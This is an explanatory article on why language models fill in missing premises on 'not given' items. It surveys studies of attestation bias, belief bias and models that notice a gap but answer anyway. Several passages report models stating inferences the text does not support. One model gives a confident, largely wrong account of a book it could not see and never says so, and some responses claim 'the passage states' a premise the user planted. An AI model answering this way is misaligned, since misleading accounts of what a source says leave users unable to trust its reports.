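# Why language models fill in missing premises: "not given" judgments and unsupported conclusions

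## What a "not given" answer requires and how it goes wrong

"Not given" is the correct verdict on a statement when a text neither supports nor contradicts it. Reading exams, hiring tests and the datasets that researchers use to test computers on inference all use this verdict, under names such as "cannot say", "unknown", "neutral" and "nothing follows". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give a definite answer when the correct one is "not given", based on something the text does not contain.

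*The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf, 2024) reproduces a small example from the instructions of a commercial verbal ability test for graduate job applicants. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile of applicants on that test in the study. In the example, the employees of a company are all team members, team leaders or department managers. Every team member has a designated mentor and may not mentor anyone else. Every department manager has one designated mentee. The applicant must decide whether the statement "All employees are a mentor, a mentee, or both" is true, false or "cannot say".

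Team members have mentors and managers have mentees, so team members are mentees and managers are mentors. Nothing in the passage includes team leaders in the scheme or excludes them from it.

Suppose the company has three employees: Ana, a team member; Ben, a team leader; and Carla, a department manager. If Carla mentors Ben and Ben mentors Ana, every sentence of the passage holds and the statement is true, since Ana is a mentee, Carla is a mentor and Ben is both. If Carla mentors Ana instead, and Ben has neither a mentor nor a mentee, every sentence of the passage still holds, but the statement is false because of Ben.

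The official answer is therefore "cannot say". The missing premise is that every team leader is a mentor, a mentee or both. Anyone who answers "true" has assumed this or something stronger, because the passage already covers everybody else. The assumption is easy to make without noticing. Team members need mentors, they cannot mentor each other and each manager has only one mentee, so it seems team leaders must do the rest of the mentoring. That may well be true, but it would not show that every team leader takes part, because one of them might do all of it.

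### The three verdicts

Write T for the text and h for the statement. T entails h if h must be true whenever T is true. The verdict on h is then

- true, if T entails h
- false, if T entails not-h, the denial of h
- not given, otherwise.

As with the two versions of the company, a reader can check any "not given" answer by describing one situation in which T and h are both true and another in which T is true and h is false. If both situations are possible, "not given" is correct.

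Researchers in natural language inference, the task of classifying pairs of sentences by computer, use the same scheme with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. *When Truth Matters* (Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of inference that people accept as entailment. In a deductively valid inference, the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. In an inductively valid one, the premise is a good reason for the conclusion but does not guarantee it. The definition above admits only deductive inference. Even if nineteen companies in twenty gave every team leader a mentee, the conclusion in the mentor item would probably be true, but the correct answer would still be "not given".

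Gap-filling is answering from T plus a premise p that T lacks. The reasoning from T and p may be flawless. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that models should decline to answer, includes one from an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but leaves out the dog's weight. If a model assumes the dog weighs 8 kg, the answer is 40 mg, and if it assumes 20 kg, the answer is 100 mg. The multiplication is right in both cases, but the question as asked supports neither dose.

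*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats such mistakes as answers to a different question, one that includes details the model made up. This fits the definition well, since an answer from T plus p would often be a good one if the user had supplied p.

"Not given" is also a claim about the text rather than an expression of personal doubt, so a reader can make it with complete confidence. An employee who knows that every team leader in the company has a mentee should still answer "cannot say", because the question is about what follows from the passage.

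### What a strict reader may still use

A strict reader has to bring some knowledge to the text, most clearly the meanings of words, or nothing would follow from it except its own sentences. The mentor passage never describes team members as mentees, but somebody with a mentor is a mentee, so that conclusion must be true if the passage is. In a similar example from Gubelmann and colleagues, anyone who claims that a company harmed national security is also committed to the weaker claim that somebody or something did.

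Paraphrase and arithmetic on numbers that the text supplies are safe for the same reason. "Nadia sold the car to Omar" and "Omar bought the car from Nadia" entail each other. If a box holds four red pens, three blue pens and nothing else, it holds seven pens.

Instructions for such tasks differ in how much outside knowledge they allow. Slides by Dobnik on FraCaS, a suite of inference problems, quote strict instructions to answer only from the sentences given, without using any other knowledge, and to choose "don't know" if the information is not there. Gubelmann and colleagues report that the instructions for MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs, allowed the people who wrote the pairs to use what they knew about the world. There is dispute about where the meaning of a word ends and facts about the world begin, but the mentor item clearly concerns a fact about the world, because the definition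 of "team leader" doesn't settle whether Ben has a mentee.

### What silence means

The three verdicts assume that a claim is unknown if the record neither establishes it nor rules it out. Computer scientists call this the open-world reading. The closed-world reading treats any claim that cannot be derived from the record as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) set out both readings for databases, where the closed one is often sensible. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, it is reasonable to conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities.

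Another of Reiter's examples shows how much the readings can differ. There are four teachers, a, b, c and d. According to the records, a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer on the closed-world reading is c and d, but on the open-world reading we cannot name anybody, because the records contain no negative facts and may be incomplete.

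Reiter states that the closed-world reading assumes complete knowledge of the subject. Timetables and payrolls come close to meeting this assumption. News stories and test passages don't meet it, because their writers select what to include.

The closed-world reading can also lead to contradictions when applied to prose. If a text contains only the sentence "Kim or Lee signed the form", one cannot derive that Kim signed, so on the closed-world reading Kim did not. The same goes for Lee, and the two denials together contradict the text. Reiter gives this case in symbols and proves that such a contradiction cannot arise in a consistent "Horn" database, where no fact or rule offers alternatives of this kind.

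A closed-world reader would answer "false" to the mentor item if the company has at least one team leader, because the passage records no mentor or mentee for team leaders and the reader would conclude that they have none. Puzzle-makers therefore have to choose a reading before marking answers. *ProofWriter* (2020), a dataset of facts and rules in English, uses both readings, but allows "unknown" as an answer only under the open-world one.

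Language models do not always follow the rule they are given for treating missing facts. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) wrote 320 scenarios for *ClosureBench* and put each to the models three times, with the same facts and question but a different rule for missing facts. In one scenario, a piece of software called Service F may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. It has passed the tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. When asked whether Service F may go into production, the model should answer "unknown" if the prompt declares the record open and "false" if the prompt declares it closed. In the third version, the prompt lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and only missing facts of those kinds count as false.

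Of the six models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, which suggests that the items are clear. The others erred in both directions. When the prompt listed which kinds of fact were complete, Mistral Medium 3.5 was always right where a missing fact meant "unknown", but only 57% of the time where it meant "false", often answering "unknown" instead. DeepSeek V4 Flash made the opposite mistake in a variant with two sources, only one of them complete. In about 30% of the relevant cases, it treated a fact missing from the incomplete source as false. The items were template sentences with the rule stated. Ordinary documents seldom state such a rule, so a model has to work out whether a missing fact is unknown or false.

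### Four ways of breaking the rule

Under the open-world reading, a missing premise can enter an answer in several ways. The most familiar is adding a fact about the world. Suppose the text is "The bakery makes its dark loaf from rye flour" and the statement is that the dark loaf contains gluten. Rye contains gluten, so the statement is almost certainly true. But the strict verdict is still "not given", because the premise that rye contains gluten, though correct, isn't in the text.

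A reader may also strengthen a claim that the text makes. For example, "The council lowered the speed limit in March, and accidents fell in April" gives only the order of events, but a reader may conclude that the lower limit reduced accidents. Similarly, a reader may take "Some tenants complained about the heating" to mean that all the tenants did. These errors are harder to catch than an added fact because nearly every word of the wrong answer comes from the text.

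Readers who treat a claim as false because a text doesn't mention it are applying the closed-world reading to a text that nobody has said is complete. For example, a hotel leaflet mentions a pool and a gym, and a reader concludes that the hotel has no sauna. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, guarded against this error when they built a multiple-choice test from research papers. They accepted a wrong option only if evidence in the paper contradicted it, because a claim can be true even if the paper doesn't mention it.

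Finally, the premise may come from the question. Suppose the text is "Dr Osei joined the hospital in 2019 and works in cardiology", and somebody asks why Dr Osei gave up surgery. The reply "to specialise in the heart" relies on a premise found only in the question, that Dr Osei used to practise surgery and stopped. Gubelmann and colleagues explain that a question cannot serve as evidence because a person who asks one makes no claim, so nothing follows from it, even though it may presuppose a good deal. People who label data make this mistake too. MNLI uses the question "Did Loral harm national security?" as a premise and labels the statement that national security was not in danger as a contradiction.

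One item can lead to more than one of these mistakes. On the mentor item, relying on a belief about how companies usually organise mentoring leads to "true", while treating the text's not mentioning something as a denial leads to "false".

### Two opposite errors

A definite answer to a "not given" item is a false commitment. Answering "not given" is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. Abstaining when the text settles the matter is the opposite error, over-abstention. If the mentor passage had also included the sentence "Every team leader has a mentor", "cannot say" would be over-abstention.

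The false-commitment rate is the share of "not given" items on which a model gives a definite answer. The over-abstention rate is the share of the other items on which it answers "not given". It is easy to reduce either rate to zero if the other is allowed to rise. A model that always answers "not given" has a false-commitment rate of 0% and an over-abstention rate of 100%, and a model that never gives that answer has the reverse. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, also counts plain mistakes separately, such as answering "false" where the text entails the statement.

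Wilcox and colleagues show why it helps to measure the two errors on matched items. They gave eight models 194 questions about Arctic science, with "I abstain from answering" among the options. Each question appeared once with the correct answer listed and once with a wrong answer in its place. When the correct answer was listed, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra abstained the most of all the models, and although it was somewhat sensitive to the missing answer, it also abstained often when the correct answer was listed.

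The models in this experiment had no text to read and had to rely on their own knowledge of the Arctic, so the percentages do not apply to "not given" items, but the same design can be used for them. A model's abstention rate is of little use unless we know whether it abstained on the right items. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models in 2025 and found that these older models were generally right when they abstained, and that they mostly erred by giving a definite answer to a question that had none.

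### Where the term "constraint relaxation" comes from

Here, constraint relaxation means dropping the rule that only the text counts, and gap-filling is the visible result. The term comes from two other fields. In mathematical optimisation, relaxing a problem means replacing it with a similar but easier one, often by loosening a constraint. A planner who needs a whole number of lorries may first allow fractions, knowing that this changes the problem. If the relaxed answer is 4.3 lorries, the real plan needs at least five.

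In psychology the term belongs to the study of insight, the sudden solution of a puzzle after a period of being stuck. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, give the example of a locked door in an emergency. People normally open a door without damaging it, but someone who drops that constraint can look for an axe instead of the key. In their experiments, people had to correct false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, such as IV = III + III, by moving one stick. Moving the I in IV to the right of the V gives VI = III + III. People find this hard to the extent that school arithmetic has taught them not to change the numbers in an equation at will.

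A puzzle-solver relaxes a constraint that comes from past experience, while still following the puzzle's own rules, which allow only one move. A model that fills a gap, by contrast, drops a rule of the task itself. The psychological theory does carry over in one respect, since Knoblich and colleagues do not claim that relaxation is deliberate, and using the term for a language model does not imply that the model makes a decision either.

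Most research on language models uses the terms abstention, unanswerable questions, and unsupported claims or hallucinations, which are broader than "not given". Wen and colleagues count a refusal to help with a harmful request as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include questions of opinion and questions about events after a model's training. Of their six categories, "underspecified context", where a key detail is absent, comes closest to "not given". Their "false premise" category overlaps with planted premises, although a planted premise, such as Dr Osei being a surgeon, may be true.

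## First explanation: the model answers from memory instead of the text

Suppose a text says only that Marie Curie studied in Paris, and a model must judge whether the statement "She won a Nobel Prize" follows from it. The correct verdict is "not given", but the statement will have appeared many times in any large language model's training data. According to the memory explanation of gap-filling, the model answers that the statement follows from the text because it has learned that the statement is true.

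Language models learn many facts while training to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. Writers mostly reason from true premises to true conclusions, so judging that a conclusion follows because it is true works most of the time. If models use this shortcut, their false "it follows" verdicts should be most common for familiar conclusions and should disappear when the text is about people and things the model has never read about.

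### Known facts against stated facts

Memory still influences recent models' answers when they have to respond immediately. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, gave language models statements that ranked familiar things, such as US states by population, and asked which of two items ranked higher according to the statements. The statements either matched the real order or reversed it. They determined the answer in both conditions, so a model that relied on them alone should have done equally well in each.

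Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were more accurate with the true order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. The better a model knew the real order, the worse it tended to do when the statements reversed it, as one would expect if memory was interfering. Accuracy on reversed statements rose in 98 of the 110 combinations as the researchers let the model write out more reasoning steps.

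They also erased the part of one model's internal states that encodes the real ranking. The model, Qwen3-32B, became worse at answering from memory but could still reason correctly from the statements. Disabling 32 of its attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier words, had roughly the opposite effect. The model therefore seems to use largely separate mechanisms to answer from memory and from the text.

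People showed a similar pattern when Russin and colleagues gave them eight statements ranking nine animals by weight. The 50 participants who saw a shuffled ranking were less accurate than the 49 who saw the real ranking, particularly on pairs where the statements contradicted what they knew.

None of these questions had "not given" as its answer. The results show memory overriding an answer that the text gives, whereas gap-filling happens when the text doesn't give one. Memory probably has even more influence in that case, since nothing in the text contradicts it, but testing this requires a different experiment.

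### Where the idea of attestation bias comes from

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) designed such an experiment in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They used a dataset of pairs of short sentences. Both sentences in a pair mention the same two things, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis.

The researchers first showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested, meaning the model had probably seen it stated in training.

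They then kept the hypothesis and swapped the verb phrase in the premise for a random one that fitted the same kinds of names. For example, they replaced "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which supports the hypothesis that Bush is a politician from Texas, with "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't. The models could choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, so they could always answer that the hypothesis didn't follow.

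After the swap, nearly every "entailment" verdict is wrong. GPT-3.5 gave this verdict on 41.3% of the pairs with an attested hypothesis and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for Meta's LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for Google's PaLM-540B. McKenna and colleagues named this attestation bias and traced it to training on text prediction, because LLaMA and PaLM had received no other training.

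When the researchers inspected the swapped pairs by hand, they found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so the real error rates are probably somewhat lower. A more basic limitation is that a sentence counts as "attested" if the model labels it true. The model may do so because the sentence was in its training data or because it sounds likely, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two causes.

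The bias can make a model look much better at inference than it is. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that merely recognises the second sentence gets this right. The reverse entailment fails, because a company can own another without having bought it, but a model that recognises the conclusion would still accept it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the items where recognition gives the right answer and 10.8 on the items where it gives the wrong one.

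### Names and word frequency

If names trigger the recall of stored facts, removing them should weaken the effect. McKenna and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, so that "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y", which still entails that X exports Y. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names but only 75.7% with placeholders. When the researchers substituted random well-known names, as in a sentence about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples, the figure fell to 55.3%. Memory had evidently contributed to many of the model's correct answers too.

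The placeholders also exposed a second bias, which depends on how common the words are. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs. A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the premise has the rarer verb phrase, regardless of what the phrases mean. The researchers estimated the frequencies from Google's counts of words in books.

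With ordinary names, the two biases are hard to separate because a hypothesis may be familiar and also use a common verb. Placeholders remove the familiarity but keep the verbs. When shown the placeholder hypotheses alone, GPT-3.5 judged only two to be true, so recalled facts could explain hardly any of its remaining errors. All three models gave fewer false "entailment" verdicts than with ordinary names, but these verdicts were now 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely when the premise had the rarer verb phrase as when it had the more common one.

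Both biases come from the training data, but only attestation bias involves recalling a fact, so a model can make the frequency error even about someone who doesn't exist.

### Training a model to disregard what it knows

If memory causes the errors, training a model on inferences that memory can't help with should reduce them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*. They collected rules from news stories, such as that a person assassinated in a place died there, and filled them with random names. In one training example, the premise is that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London, and the conclusion is that he died in London. The conclusion follows from the premise, although both are false. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models on 5,500 such pairs and 5,500 pairs in which the conclusion doesn't follow.

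They used McKenna and colleagues' random premises to measure attestation bias, calculated as the rate of "entailment" verdicts on attested hypotheses minus the rate on unattested ones. In the earlier study, this difference was 22.5 points for GPT-3.5. They also tried the simpler remedy of showing the models a few worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Original bias (points) | With step-by-step examples | After fine-tuning |
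|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Fine-tuning cut the bias by more than half in every model. Training on 18,000 examples instead of 11,000 reduced Llama-3-70B's bias further, to 5.8 points. Models trained on shuffled rules scored close to chance, so the improvement did not come merely from learning the format of the questions.

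The improvement was also largest where memory had misled the models. Cheng and colleagues scored how well each model separated entailments from other pairs, with guessing scoring about 50. Llama-3-70B's score barely changed on the original sentences (77.4 to 77.5), but it rose from 69.6 to 76.7 when well-known names had been put in at random. This is good evidence that memory caused part of the original error, although the models tested were fairly small or old, and none lost the bias completely.

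### Believable conclusions in models and people

Psychologists found a similar error in people long before language models existed. People often accept the argument that if all students read, and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the people who write essays may be students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form which concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they call the wider influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

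In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) cite this result in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, for which they gave new problems to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like the one about students, both groups called an argument valid more often when its conclusion was believable. Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models.

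The effect depended on difficulty. When people and models only had to say what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, they were nearly always right, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. On a harder task, choosing which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule, people did not do significantly better than chance overall. The slowest 15% of people beat chance when the rule was realistic, such as one about passports and foreign travel, but not when it was arbitrary. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules.

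Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside the models. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it accepted 32.5% of invalid syllogisms with true conclusions but only 2% of those with false ones. It also rejected 39% of valid syllogisms with false conclusions. The researchers took the difference between the model's average internal state when it judged an argument valid and its average when it judged one invalid. This difference is a direction in the space of internal states. They found a second direction the same way for judgments of whether statements were true or false.

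The two directions overlap considerably, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Comparisons with unrelated concepts stayed within 0.17 of zero. Pushing the model's internal state along the "true" direction also changed its judgments of validity. This is probably the most direct evidence for the memory explanation, because it shows that the model's signal for truth can cause it to answer that a conclusion follows. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found something comparable in everyday questions about cause and effect. Models matched people's answers, including their mistakes, largely through neurons that encode a question's content rather than its abstract form.

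Reasoning reduces this bias, but how much depends on the model. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 13% of invalid syllogisms with true conclusions, while the newer Qwen3-14B accepted under 1%. However, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even when the prompt told models to ignore plausibility, their written reasoning often justified the believable answer.

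*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) found almost no belief bias in the best models it tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B were each less than two percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. Weaker models had differences of up to 46.9 points, but these figures are misleading. The study counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and its totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every argument would therefore get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, and appear to have a belief bias of 52 points.

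Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the 46.9-point difference, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. When nonsense words replaced the real ones, it gave the same answer 92% of the time. It seems mostly to have rejected arguments regardless of their content.

Some reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, even follow logical form to conclusions that most people would reject. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models whether "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside." Textbook logic says yes, because it counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The models nearly always accepted such arguments. They were also generally good at rejecting arguments with an obvious missing premise, such as inferring "it is raining and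 cold" from "it is raining." Belief bias is a poor explanation for the mistakes that such models still make.

### Errors that remain without anything to remember

If memory were the whole cause, using invented names and nonsense words would remove the error, but it removes only part of it. In McKenna and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" on 18.8% of the pairs that had a random premise and a hypothesis it had not labelled true. Some of those premises did support the hypothesis, but probably too few to account for the whole figure.

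Nonsense syllogisms are a cleaner test, since nobody has beliefs about invented words. Lampinen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, had a strong tendency to label these arguments valid whether they were or not. People had a slight tendency to do the same. Gemma 3 27B made a similar error in the study by Poddar and colleagues. The study's figures imply that it accepted more than half of the invalid arguments, although few of the conclusions were believable. These models were biased toward judging arguments valid, which is a different fault from treating a conclusion as supported because it is true.

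Memory also doesn't fully explain how models fill in missing details about particular cases. Suppose a text says that Tessa bought four notebooks and paid with a £20 note, and the model is asked how much change she got. A definite answer requires the price of the notebooks, which no training document records because Tessa is fictional. The model may well have learned what notebooks usually cost, which could explain why it assumes £2 each rather than £200. But that doesn't explain why it assumes a price at all instead of saying that the price is missing. The same problem arises in the earlier question about prednisone, where the owner never gave the dog's weight.

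In an informal test in 2026, a model mixed outside facts with invention. The tester had a copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 and apparently has no digital edition. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it made of the book's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. The model found a school register online that listed Fry in the cricket team, and called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous". According to the tester, its account of the book was almost entirely wrong, and it never mentioned, at any reasoning setting, that it couldn't see the text. The test was only one question about one book, and the question's wording implied that the model had something to comment on. Still, the model is very unlikely to have been answering from memory of the passage, because it had never read it.

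## Second explanation: the model notices the gap and answers anyway

Memory doesn't explain why a model assumes any price at all for Tessa's notebooks. The second explanation of gap-filling is that models often notice when a premise such as the price is missing, or easily could, but that this has too little effect on their answers.

Researchers have looked for signs that models notice a missing premise by examining the models' replies to differently worded prompts, their written reasoning and their internal states. Replies to other prompts are the weakest evidence, because a model may notice the gap only when the prompt leads it to check.

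### Usable and inert premises

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the Normans that doesn't mention how many settlements they controlled. If a user asks for the number, the model replies that the passage doesn't give it. If the user instead asks for the total population "given that" the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each, the model answers 4,800, even though the passage supports neither the 12 nor the 400.

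To test what makes the difference, Madiraju took arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a widely used school-level set, and added one planted premise to each. Some premises were usable, meaning they supplied a number for the calculation, such as Wendi selling each item for $3. Others were inert, such as Wendi being born in Ohio. The original problem supported neither kind. Each premise concerned either a person in the problem or someone it didn't mention, which made four combinations with 150 test items each.

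Madiraju counted a response as flagged if it said that the question could not be answered from the information given, and as committed if it gave an answer. The table shows the results for premises about a person in the problem.

| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Committed, inert premise | Committed, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
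| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Premises about other people had similar effects. Overall, a usable premise lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised commitment by 9 to 37. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The drop in flagging was smaller for the larger model in each family, but it occurred in every model.

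In one item, a reader can work out that there are 14 things to sell but not their price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information, so nobody could determine the total in dollars. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the problem gave no price. Memory can't explain this answer, because the $3 came from the question.

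Some responses flagged the missing premise and still committed to an answer. With a usable premise, Gemma-4-26B flagged 78.7% of items and answered 48.7%, so it must have done both on at least 27%. Doing both isn't necessarily a fault, since a good reply to the Jones question might point out that the problem gives no price and add that at $3 each the total would be $42.

Madiraju points out that nothing in the prompts told the models to reject premises introduced in the question, and that $42 is correct if one accepts the premise, as people normally do in conversation. So the models didn't fail a check they had been asked to make. The experiment does show that whether a model checks for support depends strongly on whether it has something to calculate with. But the models were small, with 2 to 26 billion parameters. The scoring relied on matching phrases, and Madiraju audited it on only 40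 responses.

When answering questions about passages, models sometimes wrote that "the passage states" the planted premise before calculating. These responses are harder to defend, because a premise that a user asks a model to suppose is still not part of the passage.

### Asserted facts, corrupted numbers and deleted steps

Madiraju also compared asking for a missing fact with asserting it. On the word problems, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 86.7% of items when the question asked for the fact and 48.7% when it asserted the fact. The drop was 28 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

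On passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that includes unanswerable questions, Gemma-4-E2B's flagging fell by 42 points. The other two models, both Qwen, flagged at least 94% of items either way. It is more natural to count the Qwen results as a failure of the effect to carry over to passages than to call them uninformative, as Madiraju does because they were so close to 100%. The prediction was that flagging would fall, and a model that starts at 98% has plenty of room to fall.

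In another test, Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B step-by-step working with an intermediate number either deleted or replaced by a wrong one. When the change came early, the model still reached the correct final answer 41.6% of the time after a deletion, but only 18.6% after a replacement. For late changes, the figures were 97.9% and 34.5%. The model flagged the wrong number only 34% of the time. Politeness towards the user is a weak explanation for this, since the number contradicted the problem and the model could have checked it.

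If models detect gaps well but fail to act on them, they might do better as judges, since judges don't have to produce an answer. Madiraju gave the four models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some had a required step deleted, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The models accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. They also rarely objected to intact solutions, and Qwen2.5-3B replied only "VALID" to 148 of 150 items.

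Passing a solution that omits a step can be reasonable. If a solution mentions three boxes of twelve pens and then continues with "36 pens", a reader can supply the multiplication, and the answer still follows. The results therefore show that the judges were insensitive to omitted steps, but not that they accepted invalid reasoning.

Madiraju had expected judges to be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps. The three smaller models showed no such difference, and Gemma-4-26B was more lenient towards gaps, objecting to 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact and 4.7% of those with a deleted step. A judge can only find a missing step by working out what the solution should have contained, whereas an invented fact is on the page.

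Madiraju tried to make Gemma-4-E2B check before answering by having it label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This was one prompt on one small model, so other prompts may work better.

### Judging a question and answering it

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) compares judging with answering on a larger scale. The researchers collected more than 15,000 flawed science questions from students and tested models on 1,000 that two annotators had independently judged to be unsolvable or ill-posed. They gave each model the question alone, the question with a hint that it might have a problem, and a request to judge whether the question had an issue. The table shows how often the models recognised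 the flaw.

| Model | Plain question | With a hint | Asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates the models' ability. Every test question was flawed, so a model that always reported a flaw would score 100%, and the experiment did not measure how often models raise false alarms. Also, only about a quarter of the questions in the full collection lack information, while the rest contain contradictions, false claims or nonsense.

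Still, the models often identified a specific flaw. Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 identified the flaw as a judge but ignored it when answering. In about 35% of them, it did the arithmetic without checking that the situation was possible. In one question, Jake takes 561 club cards from a deck that has 543, then returns 111. As a judge, GPT-4 wrote that Jake couldn't hold more cards than there were, but when answering, it calculated that 93 were left.

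In about 25% of the pairs, GPT-4 answered an easy part of the question and ignored the rest. For example, one question equated quenching with tempering, which are different treatments of metal, and then asked how enthalpy matters in metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy but did not address the error.

Ahn and colleagues attribute another 12% or so of the pairs to a preference for seeming helpful over admitting that a question has no answer. This category is less secure because it describes a motive. In their example, GPT-4 answered a garbled question about the uses of "synclines", a type of rock fold, with a general account of oil and gas extraction. That reply could come from such a preference or from a failure to check the question. The remaining pairs, more than a quarter, fit none of the three categories.

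The researchers think models answer anyway because they write one word at a time, with no separate step for deciding whether to answer. A question that looks like an arithmetic problem is usually followed by a calculation, so the model starts calculating. The researchers therefore trained Qwen2.5-72B to begin each response by choosing, with a marker, whether to diagnose the question or answer it. They used the model's own judgements and answers as training examples. On plain questions, its recognition of flaws rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions without such flaws, barely changed.

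This is better evidence than the comparison of prompts. The model learned to object from its own judgements, without a stronger teacher, and its steady GPQA score suggests that it hadn't learned to object to everything. The trained models still filled some gaps, though. When given a question about how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill in ten years, with no pool size, one model assumed 200,000 litres and answered 0.9125.

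### Gaps that models mention in their reasoning

Comparisons between prompts don show whether a model noticed the gap in a particular case where it filled it. For models that reason in writing, one can check by reading the reasoning. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the reasoning recognised that information was missing and whether the final answer abstained. They validated these judgments against human annotators.

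DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the gap on 45.3% of questions with missing information but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models therefore abstained only about 40% of the time when they had recognised a gap.

This explanation fits fewer than half of each model's failures. The DeepSeek model failed to abstain on 81.4% of the questions, and it had recognised the gap in only about a third of those failures. The Qwen model had recognised it in about two fifths of its failures. In the rest, the written reasoning contained no sign that the model had noticed the gap.

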